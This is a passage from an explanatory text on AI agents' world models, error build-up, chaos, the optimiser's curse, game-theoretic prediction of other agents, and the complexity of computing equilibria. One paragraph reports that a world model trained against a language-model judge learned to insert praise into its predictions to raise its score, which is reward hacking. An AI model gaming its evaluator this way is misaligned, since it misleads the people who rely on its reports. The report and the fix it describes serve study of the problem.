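| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

All four agents became safer on the office tasks, but only one did on the household tasks. On the office tasks, the check also made the models process more than six times as much text.

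Even the gains on the office tasks may have little to do with accurate prediction. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for the Qwen agent with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

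Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using seven models. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model would catch dangerous actions. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that calls every action safe is 95 per cent accurate and misses every danger. Several models caught a much smaller share of risks beyond the first step, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable.

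### Small errors add up

One reason that predictions get worse with distance is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance of a run of 100 steps without any error is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

The chance is 90 per cent for a run of 10 steps. The TextWorld results show that not every error ruins a plan. But errors are often not independent, because the model bases each prediction on the one before. After a mistake, it may have to continue from a state unlike any in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

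WebDreamer had this problem when Gu and colleagues let it simulate more than one step ahead. Its advantage over the agent without simulation was largest at one step and shrank at two or three. To simulate a second step, the language model had to propose an action on a page that existed only as a description, and it often proposed clicking on something the description didn't include. As a result, every plan looked plausible, and the scorer had trouble telling good plans from bad ones.

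The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved for reinforcement learning around 2000, limits how much damage such errors can do. In one version, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model knows the reward for each step. For every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. Then for any policy $\pi$ and a horizon of $H$ steps, the value $\hat V^\pi$ that the model predicts and the true value $V^\pi$ satisfy

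$$|\hat V^\pi-V^\pi|\le \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

To see why, suppose the policy runs in the model and in the real world side by side, with chance events matched as closely as possible. At each step the two runs separate with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability that they have separated by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. Once separated, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference at step $t$ is therefore at most $t\varepsilon$, and summing over all $H$ steps gives the formula.

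With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the predicted total for 10 steps is off by at most 0.55 points out of 10. For 100 steps the limit is 50.5 points out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. The loss from choosing the policy that looks best in the model can be twice as large, because the model may overrate that policy and underrate the truly best one.

The lemma also requires the model to be accurate for every state and action. A test on recorded data measures only the average error in situations like those in the records, and a search may lead the agent to very different ones.

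### Chaos

Even a perfect model can't predict far ahead if small differences in the starting state grow quickly. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The simulated weather soon looked nothing like the first run's.

A simpler system shows how this happens. Its rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. If an agent knows this rule exactly but measures the starting number with an error of one millionth, the error in its prediction doubles at every step. After 19 steps the error is about 0.5, and the prediction is no better than a guess.

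More generally, an initial error $\delta_0$ in a chaotic system grows roughly as $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that depends on the system. If the agent can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, it can predict for a time of about

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend a prediction only slightly. In the doubling example, measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten steps.

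Averages can remain predictable after the details become unpredictable. From almost any starting point, the number in the example spends half its time below 0.5. An agent that maximises expected utility needs only probabilities, so it can run many rollouts from slightly different starting states and count the results. Weather centres have made forecasts this way since the early 1990s. But far enough ahead, two actions may give the same probabilities, and then simulation provides no reason to prefer either.

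### The optimiser's curse

Errors in prediction also affect which action the agent chooses. Suppose Winfield's robot has 30 candidate actions that are all equally good, and its estimate of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error. The estimates are right on average, but the robot picks the action with the highest estimate, and that is likely to be one it has overrated. On average, it overrates the winner by about two standard deviations. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It gets worse as the number of actions grows:

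| Candidate actions | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If all the actions really are equally good, the result will fall short of the robot's estimate, but the robot loses nothing by its choice. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose the delivery robot has one route that is certain to save 2 minutes and 29 unfamiliar routes that save no time. Its estimates for the unfamiliar routes have errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The chance that at least one of them appears to save more than 2 minutes is over 99 per cent. The robot will almost always give up the good route for a useless one, with an estimated saving of about 4 minutes on average.

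More rollouts reduce random sampling error but not errors in the model, which affect every rollout. A wider search can even make the agent's choice worse, because the agent has more chances to find an action that the model overrates. This effect is weaker when the model's errors are similar across actions. For example, a model that underestimates every route's travel time by 3 minutes still ranks the routes correctly.

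The Qwen Team ran into a related problem when they trained their world model to get high scores from a language model judge. The world model learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the score without making the predictions more accurate. Among other remedies, the team based a tenth of the reward on programs that checked the predictions against fixed rules, which praise can't influence.

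Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate according to how reliable it is. Suppose the true savings on unfamiliar routes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the estimates again have errors with a standard deviation of 2. By Bayes' rule, the robot should multiply each estimate by

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+2^2}=0.2$$

An apparent saving of 4 minutes then counts as 0.8 minutes, and the robot keeps to the route it knows. To make this adjustment, the robot needs to know roughly how much routes usually vary and how large its own errors are.

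### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

An agent can estimate its own errors by training an ensemble of several world models on the same data, each from a different random start. The models tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and disagree about unfamiliar ones. In 2018 Kurtland Chua and colleagues planned with an ensemble in simulated robot-control tasks. In one task, making a two-legged figure run, their agent needed an eighth as much experience as a leading method that used no world model.

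The agent can then subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\kappa\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ measures how uncertain the prediction is, and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the agent should be. Suppose five models predict that an unfamiliar route will save 9, 8, 4, 1 and −2 minutes. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 4.1. With $\kappa=1$ the route scores −0.1, so the robot takes the route that saves 2 minutes for certain. With $\kappa=0.25$ the unfamiliar route scores 3, so the robot takes it instead.

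In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to train policies from recorded data alone, and their method did better than earlier ones on most of the standard tests they tried. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from human play has a similar purpose, since the model is most reliable in situations the human players encountered.

Neither method detects an error that all the models share. If the robot has visited the gate only on weekdays, all five models may make the same wrong prediction about Sundays. Penalties can also prevent an agent from correcting its model, because an agent that avoids everything uncertain never collects the data it needs.

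### Short rollouts and replanning

Since errors build up with each simulated step, an agent can also simulate fewer steps. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues trained policies on short simulated runs, each starting from a state the agent had actually visited. On one task, controlling a four-legged figure, the policy did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million.

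A short rollout misses delayed effects. In Kanwal and colleagues' social network, for example, looking only two steps ahead led to the wrong policy. MuZero and Dreamer reduce this problem by adding an estimate of the reward after the rollout ends. That estimate is also learned from data and can be wrong, but it means the agent doesn't have to predict every later step.

Agents can also limit errors by replanning. The agent carries out only the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again from there, as WebDreamer does after every click. The real page replaces the predicted one, so errors in the prediction don't carry over into the next plan. Li and colleagues also found that real observations reduced the drift in their simulated shopping runs.

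Replanning can't undo an action, so it doesn't help if the first step is to delete a file or send a payment. An agent that reconsiders too often may also keep switching plans, as Winfield's robot did.

### The gap between simulator and reality

Some errors remain because the simulator leaves out something that affects the result. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) is a benchmark for cases in which the result of an action depends on something the screen doesn't show. Two phones can display the same message and "Send" button when only one has a connection. A model that sees just the screen and the action can't predict which message will be sent, however much data it has. It could give a probability for each result, or the agent could check the connection first.

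A simulator of a physical robot may have the wrong friction, weight or sensor noise. Such errors are probably one reason why Blum and colleagues' robot kept its distance less well in a real corridor than in a simulated one. Designers can prepare a policy for these errors by training it in many versions of the simulator. In 2018 OpenAI researchers trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand's fingers, and varied the friction, the size of the block and many other properties between runs. On the real hand, the policy typically managed 13 turns in a row before it failed. A policy trained without this variation usually failed on the first turn.

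This works for properties, such as friction, that the designer knows to vary and that don't depend on what the robot is about to do. But another driver or a rival company may change its behaviour in response to what it expects the agent to do.

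## Predicting other agents by solving a game

Suppose a rival company's robot leaves the depot at the same time as the delivery robot every morning and can take the same two routes. The gate is now always open, but the courtyard is so narrow that two robots entering it block each other, and each loses 2 minutes. A robot alone in the courtyard still saves 4 minutes, and a robot that takes the side street still saves 2, whatever the other robot does.

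In the delivery robot's records of 100 mornings, the rival took the side street on 95. If the robot treats its rival as it treated the gate, it expects the courtyard to save $0.95\times4-0.05\times2=3.7$ minutes, and goes that way. But the rival may have similar records and a similar program, in which case it also chooses the courtyard and both get stuck. If each robot then assumes that the other will repeat its latest choice, both take the side street the next day, the courtyard the day after, and so on. On average they save nothing, though either could have saved 2 minutes a day by always taking the side street.

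Longer records wouldn't solve this, because each robot acts on its prediction and so makes the other's prediction wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Game Theory and Ethics* defines game theory as the study of interdependent rational choice, and contrasts it with decision theory, in which an agent chooses independently of other agents.

### Nash equilibrium

To describe the problem as a game, a designer lists the players, the strategies each can use, and the payoffs. A strategy is a plan that gives a player's action in every situation it might face. A payoff is the value of a result by one player's own standards. The table lists the delivery robot's payoff first.

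| | Rival takes courtyard | Rival takes side street |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes courtyard | −2, −2 | 4, 2 |
| Robot takes side street | 2, 4 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the strategy that serves a player best, given what the others do. The delivery robot's best response is the side street if its rival takes the courtyard, and the courtyard if its rival takes the side street. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. This game has an equilibrium in which the robot takes the courtyard and its rival takes the side street, and another in which they swap.

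The game also has an equilibrium in which each robot chooses at random, taking the courtyard one time in three. If the rival does this, the robot can expect $\tfrac23\times4-\tfrac13\times2=2$ minutes from the courtyard, the same as from the side street, so it can't gain by changing its strategy. The same is true for the rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash proved that a game with finitely many combinations of strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any predictable choice loses to some other choice, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

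An equilibrium is useful as a prediction because it remains correct when the players know about it. If both robots expect the delivery robot to take the courtyard and the rival to take the side street, neither has a reason to do anything else.

### The trust game

When players move in turn, a game tree describes the situation better than a table. Each node is a point where one player chooses, each branch is an action, and each end of the tree gives a payoff for every player. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) uses the trust game as its main example. The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the game in 1995.

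Player 1 starts with $100. She can give some of it to the experimenter, who triples the gift and hands it to player 2. He can then return some of what he received. In Conitzer and colleagues' simplified tree, player 1 gives $0, $50 or $100, and player 2 returns a multiple of $100. There are seven possible endings, and the table shows how many dollars each player has in each, with player 1 first:

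| Player 1 gives | Player 2 returns $0 | Returns $100 | Returns $200 | Returns $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100, 0 | – | – | – |
| $50 | 50, 150 | 150, 50 | – | – |
| $100 | 0, 300 | 100, 200 | 200, 100 | 300, 0 |

The standard way to solve such a tree is backward induction. The program starts at the nodes where the last choices are made. At each one, it finds the best action for the player who chooses there and labels the node with the payoffs that action gives to all the players. In the course slides *Backward Induction*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe these labels as extending the payoffs from the ends of the tree to the nodes inside it. The program can therefore treat a labelled node as an ending, move up a level and repeat. Bellman's method for Markov decision processes works backwards in the same way, but a single agent makes all the choices.

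If each player cares only about their own money, player 2 keeps everything he receives, so the node after a gift of $50 gets the label (50, 150) and the node after a gift of $100 gets (0, 300). Player 1 then chooses between ending up with $100, $50 or $0, and she gives nothing. If she had given everything and player 2 had returned $200, each would have been $100 better off. He could promise beforehand to return the money, but once he had the $300 he would gain by breaking the promise, so under backward induction player 1 expects him to break it. Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that doesn't depend on threats or promises that a player would have no reason to carry out.

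### An agent that cares about both players

Suppose an artificial agent plays as player 1 and maximises the sum of the square roots of both players' money. The square root makes an extra dollar count for more when the player receiving it has less. Going from nothing to $100 adds 10 to the sum, while going from $100 to $200 adds only about 4.1.

| Agent gives | Player 2 returns $0 | Returns $100 | Returns $200 | Returns $300 |
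|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | – | – | – |
| $50 | 19.3 | 19.3 | – | – |
| $100 | 17.3 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |

If the agent expects player 2 to keep everything, it should give $50, because a gift of $100 would leave it with nothing. If it expects him to return $100 or $200 out of $300, it should give the full $100. The right act therefore depends on a prediction about someone else's choice, even though the agent's values stay the same. If $p$ is the chance that he returns $100 or $200, and otherwise he returns nothing, giving everything is better when

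$$24.1p+17.3(1-p)>19.3$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.29.

An agent with different values might not need the prediction. Whatever player 2 returns, the players have $100 between them if player 1 gives nothing, $200 if she gives $50 and $300 if she gives $100, so an agent that maximised the total would always give everything.

Now suppose the artificial agent is player 2, with the same square-root values, and player 1 is a selfish person. After a gift of $100, the agent scores 24.1 whether it returns $100 or $200. After a gift of $50, it scores 19.3 whether it returns nothing or $100. Player 1's choice depends on how she expects the agent to break these ties. If she expects the larger returns, she gives everything and ends up with $200. If she expects the smaller ones, she can't end up with more than her original $100, so she may give nothing, and the agent then scores only 10.

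Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, argues more generally that a player who is indifferent between two outcomes can't treat the choice as unimportant, because it may affect other players, who may then act in ways that matter to the indifferent player. Megiddo argues that a rational player can break ties by looking at the other players' payoffs, for instance on the principle of tit for tat. Here that would mean returning the larger amount to someone who has just made a gift.

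### How people play

If people were selfish and expected others to be selfish, nobody would send any money in the trust game. In the 1995 experiment, each player started with $10. According to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), 30 of the 32 people who could send money did so. The average amount sent was $5.16, and the average amount returned was $4.66. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that senders also lost money on average in many later experiments.

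Berg and colleagues also ran a version in which new players first saw the results of earlier games. According to the economics teaching site EconPort, senders sent $5.36 on average and got back $6.46. Only 3 of 28 sent nothing, but the increase in the amount sent was not statistically significant.

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications covering more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders sent half of their money, and those playing as player 2 returned 37 per cent of what they had available.

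*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger and more detailed single experiment, in which 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA played for real money. Both players started with 10 units, worth $10 in the USA. Everyone played both roles, and as player 2 they stated in advance how much they would return for each amount they might receive.

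Senders sent 60 per cent of their money on average. Forty per cent of them sent exactly half, 28 per cent sent everything, and only 5 per cent sent nothing, as selfish play predicts. On average, senders expected to get back 9 units if they sent 5. Player 2 would then have 25 units, including the 10 he started with, and returned 37 per cent on average, or just over 9. The senders' forecasts were therefore about right, while backward induction with selfish players would have predicted a return of zero.

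That average includes two common choices. Many people returned the 5 units they had received from the sender, and many others returned 10, which left both players with 15. An agent therefore can't work out from the average alone how likely it is to make a loss.

Individual choices were much harder to predict than averages. Kovacs and colleagues also had the participants play a dictator game, in which one person divides 10 units with a stranger who has no say. The amount someone gave in that game explained 12.5 per cent of the variation in how much they sent in the trust game, while the return they expected explained 6.6 per cent. Adding attitudes to risk, personal characteristics and country still left 82 per cent of the variation unexplained.

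The psychologist Joachim Krueger argues that people can only roughly estimate the chance of a stranger returning money, and that they do best to rely on rules of thumb. But a rough estimate is sometimes enough. The agent with square-root values only has to know whether the chance of getting its gift back is above 29 per cent. *Neuromarketing and consumer neuroscience* notes that in the 1995 experiment, when players had not seen earlier results, player 2 returned more than the sender had sent in about a third of cases. When players had seen earlier results, 13 of the 24 who received more than a token amount did so. Both shares are above 29 per cent, the first only just, so the agent would give everything in either case. But they come from small groups playing for $10, so an agent with $100 at stake should treat them with caution.

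Another reason for caution is that people may treat an artificial agent differently from a person. In the experiments *Trust games* covers, people sent less money when they played with a simulated counterpart.

An agent can also learn to predict people from data on many games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, trained a neural network on more than 90,000 choices that people made in over 2,400 two-player games. It predicted their choices more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. Such a network would probably predict how a person will play an unfamiliar game for the first time better than an equilibrium would. But if people learn that an agent relies on it, they may change how they play, as the rival robot did.

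### Several equilibria

Even when every player is rational, solving a game may not give a definite prediction, because the game can have several equilibria. The two robots' game has three. If each robot works out all three and prepares for the one in which it gets the courtyard, they meet in the middle of the courtyard. To avoid this, they need something outside the payoffs, such as a rule that the older company's robot goes first. Drivers solve a similar problem by keeping to the same side of the road. Either side would work, so an agent in a new country has to find out which one people use.

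Repetition adds more equilibria. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* notes that selfish players may come to trust each other if they expect to play again. Suppose player 1 gives $100 in every game until player 2 fails to return $200, and never gives anything after that. After each game, the chance that they play another is $\delta$. If player 2 keeps everything, he gets $300 once. If he returns $200 every time, he can expect a total of

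$$\frac{100}{1-\delta}$$

which is at least $300 when $\delta$ is two-thirds or more. At $\delta=0.8$ he would get $500 by being honest, so trust is an equilibrium even though both players are selfish. But so is never giving and never returning anything. An agent that meets a stranger can't tell from the payoffs which of these the stranger expects.

### Guessing what others want

The agent also has to know the payoffs. In an experiment it can see how much money each player would get, but not how much they care about fairness, their reputation or each other. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) models this by adding a second game, about conscience, to the one about money, and concludes that player 1 can then rationally send any amount, depending on what she believes about player 2. This fits the experiments better than selfish play does, but the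 model predicts very little until someone has measured those beliefs.

The simpler assumption that player 2 values each of player 1's dollars at a fraction $\alpha < 1$ of a dollar of his own doesn't explain why he returns money. Each dollar he returns costs him 1 and brings him only $\alpha$, so he would keep everything. He would return some if, like the agent with square-root values, he thought money mattered more to the person who had less.

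Conitzer and colleagues think that any fixed payoffs of this kind miss something, because what player 2 ought to do also depends on what player 1 has done. Suppose player 2 had won $300 in a lottery and met a stranger with no money. The two would have the same amounts as the players do after a gift of $100 in the trust game, but many people would say player 2 owed the stranger less. In the trust game, player 1 is poor because she relied on player 2, and keeping everything would betray her. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a program has to work out what the players owe each other while it solves the game, and can't just write their concern for each other into the payoffs beforehand.

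Kovacs and colleagues found only partial support for this view. They measured reciprocity by how much more a person put into a shared project when others contributed more. People who scored higher returned more in the trust game, especially after receiving small amounts. However, the amount someone gave in the dictator game, where nobody had done them a favour, explained 10 per cent of the variation in returns, more than any other factor. General generosity may therefore explain much of what looks like repaying trust.

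### Solving the game more than once

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008), in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*, proposed a procedure that takes betrayal into account. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a program solves the game, changes the players' preferences based on the solution, and solves it again. After each round, player 2 wants player 1 to get at least what player 1 could have got in the previous solution, unless this would leave player 2 with less than he would have got in that solution.

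On the simplified trust game the procedure works as follows, if player 2 keeps whatever he doesn't owe:

| Round | Player 1 should end up with at least | Player 2 returns after a gift of $50 | Returns after a gift of $100 | Player 1 gives | Final amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $0 | $0 | $0 | 100, 0 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $50 | 150, 50 |
| 3 | $150 | $100 | $200 | $100 | 200, 100 |

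The first round is ordinary selfish play, which leaves player 1 with $100. In the second round, player 2 must leave her with at least that much. If she gives $50, he must return $100, because the simplified game doesn't allow a smaller return. She ends up with $150, which becomes the new minimum. In the third round, he must therefore return $200 if she gives $100, so she gives everything. Another round changes nothing, since no other gift could bring her as much as $200.

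The result depends on the size of the steps. If player 2 could return any amount, in the second round he would return exactly what player 1 gave. She would then end up with $100 whatever she did, so whether she gave anything would depend on how she broke the tie.

Conitzer and colleagues' slides include another example, the parking game. A driver is waiting for a parking space and blocking the car behind. If she keeps waiting, her payoff is 3 and the other driver's is 0. If she moves aside, he can either drive past, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal the space, which gives her 0 and him 3. A selfish driver would steal the space, so backward induction predicts that she won't move. Under Letchford and colleagues' procedure, he owes her at least the 3 she could have had by waiting, so he drives past, and each driver gets 1 more than if she had waited.

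This is too optimistic as a prediction of how everyone behaves, since senders in many experiments lost money. An agent can instead assume that a fraction $q$ of potential partners follow the procedure and the rest are selfish. A selfish player 1 who gives $100 can expect $200q$ dollars back, so she should give it only if $q$ is above one half. An agent with square-root values should give it if $q$ is above 0.29. If both predict that $q$ is 0.4, the selfish player gives nothing and the agent with square-root values gives everything.

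### More players and simultaneous moves

Letchford and colleagues defined their procedure only for two players with perfect information, meaning that each can see everything that has happened so far, as in chess. Poker doesn't meet this condition because players can't see each other's cards. The two robots at the depot don't meet it either, because each has to choose before it sees what the other has done. Extending the procedure to three or more players is also difficult because player 2 may owe money to two people and not have enough for both.

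Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021), in *Limited-trust equilibria*, suggest an alternative that covers any number of players and simultaneous moves. Each player considers the strategies that lower its own payoff by no more than its limit $\delta_i$ compared with its selfish best response, and picks the one with the highest total payoff across all players. This could explain why someone gives up a bus seat to an injured stranger but wouldn't give up a car. If players instead put a fixed weight on other people's payoffs, anyone willing to lose €1 so that another person gains €2 would also have to be willing to lose €100 so that the other gains €200.

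Murray and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game with simultaneous moves. In their trials on randomly generated games, two players with the same modest limit $\delta$ each gained an average of about $\delta$ per game over ordinary equilibrium play, because the favours they received were worth more than those they did. In the trust game, however, the idea explains why player 1 gives money but not why player 2 returns any. Giving money raises the total, so player 1 has a reason to give as much as her limit allows, but returning it only moves money from one player to the other.

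Other researchers start from the principle that players should choose the strategy they would want everyone to choose. Economists call the result a Kantian equilibrium. At the depot, robots that followed this principle and couldn't randomise would both take the side street, leaving the courtyard empty. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) finds that these equilibria can be intractable to compute, that players do badly when they fail to coordinate, and that the idea is hard to extend to games in general. In the trust game, for example, the players have different options, so it isn't clear what it would mean for both to choose the same strategy.

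### What a game tree leaves out

Some moral distinctions don't appear in a game tree. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, a runaway train is about to kill player 2. Player 1 can do nothing, or she can switch the train to another track, where it will kill player 3. The payoffs for the three players are (0, −100, 0) if she does nothing and (0, 0, −100) if she switches it. The branches are identical except for which player dies, and the labels "do nothing" and "switch" aren't formally part of the game. Yet many people, including many philosophers, think that switching the train is wrong because it does harm, while leaving it alone only allows harm.

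A consequentialist agent that values the two lives equally doesn't need this distinction to make its own choice, but does need it to predict what a person at the switch will do. Most people would probably not divert the train, but the payoffs alone would give the agent no reason to think one action more likely than the other.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at each decision point as the passive one, but someone would still have to decide which action that is. If an automatic system were about to switch the train and a person could prevent this by pressing a button, it is unclear whether the passive choice would be leaving the button alone or leaving the train on its track. Conitzer and colleagues add that a game tree may need to record what each player deserves because of events before the game began.

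People's judgements also change with the wording of a dilemma, and even with the order in which they read several dilemmas. An agent predicting those judgements has to reproduce such effects, but may have to avoid them when making its own judgements if these are to be consistent. For prediction, Conitzer and colleagues propose training a program on people's judgements of many dilemmas and giving it the verdict of a procedure like Letchford and colleagues' as one piece of evidence.

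## What it costs to compute an equilibrium

Before an agent can solve a game, it needs a description of it. The two robots' game at the depot takes eight numbers, one payoff for each robot in each of four cells. With ten players and three actions each, the table needs a payoff for every player in every combination of actions:

$$10\times3^{10}=590{,}490$$

A payoff table for a game with twenty players and three actions each needs nearly 70 billion numbers. In *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden point out that many problems about such games look easy "for the wrong reason". A program that reads the table once runs in polynomial time only because its running time is measured against the length of the table, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

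Many games have a structure that allows a shorter description. Suppose ten drivers in single file each choose among three actions, and each driver's payoff depends only on that driver's action and those of the drivers directly in front and behind. The eight drivers in the middle need 27 numbers each and the two at the ends need 9 each, for a total of 234. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) calls this a graphical game, because each player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and those of its neighbours in a network. If instead the drivers are interchangeable, and each payoff depends only on the driver's own action and how many others choose each action, 165 numbers are enough.

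A compact description of the game saves the agent from estimating half a million payoffs. Whether it also makes the game easier to solve depends on the kind of equilibrium the agent is looking for.

### Two players with opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a thief is trying to intercept the delivery robot. If both choose the courtyard, the thief takes three parcels. If both choose the side street, where there are passers-by, the thief takes only one. Otherwise the thief takes none.

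If the robot takes the courtyard with probability $p$, it expects to lose $3p$ parcels when the thief waits there and $1-p$ when the thief waits in the side street. To limit its worst case, it looks for the smallest $v$ that satisfies

$$3p\le v,\qquad 1-p\le v,\qquad 0\le p\le1$$

The answer is $p=\tfrac14$ and $v=0.75$. The thief can guarantee an average of 0.75 parcels by waiting in the courtyard a quarter of the time, so these two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

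This is a linear program, a problem in which the unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' guarantees always meet in this way, and Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a computer can solve linear programs in polynomial time. A zero-sum game is therefore tractable if the agent has the full table. The robot doesn't have to predict what the thief will do, because its average loss is at most 0.75 whatever the thief chooses.

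### The end of the line

Most games aren't zero-sum. The robots at the depot, for instance, both lose time if they block each other. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from the 1960s, finds a Nash equilibrium of any two-player game. It is usually fast, but on some games it takes exponentially many steps. In 2006 Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with several players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, extended the result to two-player games.

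PPAD is a class of search problems based on the following puzzle:

1. There are $2^n$ points, and each has a name made of $n$ binary digits.
2. Arrows connect some of the points. Each point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out.
3. A short program gives the points immediately before and after any point.
4. The point 00…0 has an arrow leading out but none leading in, so it is the start of a line.
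5. The task is to find another point where a line starts or ends.

Such a point must exist. There are finitely many points, so the line from 00…0 must either end or loop back. It can't loop back, because the starting point has no incoming arrow and every later point on the line already has the only one allowed. But with $n=100$, following the line at a billion points a second could take 40 trillion years, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

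A problem is in PPAD if a computer can quickly convert it into this puzzle. It is PPAD-complete if a computer can also quickly convert the puzzle into that problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast way to find one would also be a fast way to find the ends of these lines.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is a search problem, whereas NP consists of yes-or-no questions, so "NP-complete" is the wrong label for it. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), asking instead whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is trivial, because the answer is always yes. The search problem is also unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, someone could turn every 3-SAT problem into a game whose equilibria revealed whether the problem had a solution. When the problem had no solution, any equilibrium of the game would be a short, easily checked proof of that. Most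 complexity theorists doubt that such short proofs always exist.

PPAD-completeness is somewhat weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD is tractable, but these problems could be tractable even if P and NP differ.

An agent might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues proved that finding one is still PPAD-complete if $\varepsilon$ has to shrink polynomially as the number of actions $n$ grows. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, an agent can search through strategies that mix only about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ actions. This takes roughly $n^{\log n/\varepsilon^2}$ steps, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016)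 lists a polynomial-time method, but it guarantees only $\varepsilon=0.3393$, so a player might still gain about a third of the payoff range by switching.

These results also matter when judging whether an equilibrium is a good prediction. Daskalakis and colleagues write that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." If no computer could find a game's equilibrium in a reasonable time, an agent has little reason to expect the other players to have reached one.

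### The best equilibrium

A consequentialist agent that can influence which equilibrium the players reach will want the one with the best consequences, such as the highest total welfare. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that it is NP-hard to tell whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with high welfare.

Their proof turns a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables into a game. Each player can name a setting, such as "$x$ is true", name a variable, name a condition, or opt out. If the conditions have a solution, the game has an equilibrium in which each player names one of the solution's $n$ settings at random and gets 1.

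A player might try to do better by naming a condition. This pays 2 if the other player's setting doesn't satisfy that condition, and $2-n$ if it does. In a solution, at least one of the $n$ settings satisfies each condition, so the player can expect at most

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\times2+\frac1n\times(2-n)=1$$

which is no improvement. If some condition were unsatisfied, naming it would pay 2, and the settings would no longer be an equilibrium. The remaining payoffs stop players from contradicting each other or leaving out variables. In the only other equilibrium, both players opt out and get nothing.

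An agent that could tell whether the good equilibrium exists could therefore tell whether the conditions have a solution. Finding an equilibrium that guarantees even 1 per cent of the best possible welfare is NP-hard, because the alternative to the good equilibrium has zero welfare.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem only a little easier. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (Austrin and Braverman, 2011) gives a simple method for finding one with the best welfare when $\varepsilon$ is one half. Getting near-best welfare with a smaller $\varepsilon$ is as hard as the hidden clique problem, which is related to Fortnow's search for mutual friends. In the hidden clique problem, coin flips decide who is friends with whom, someone secretly makes everyone in one small group friends with one another, and the program has to find that group.

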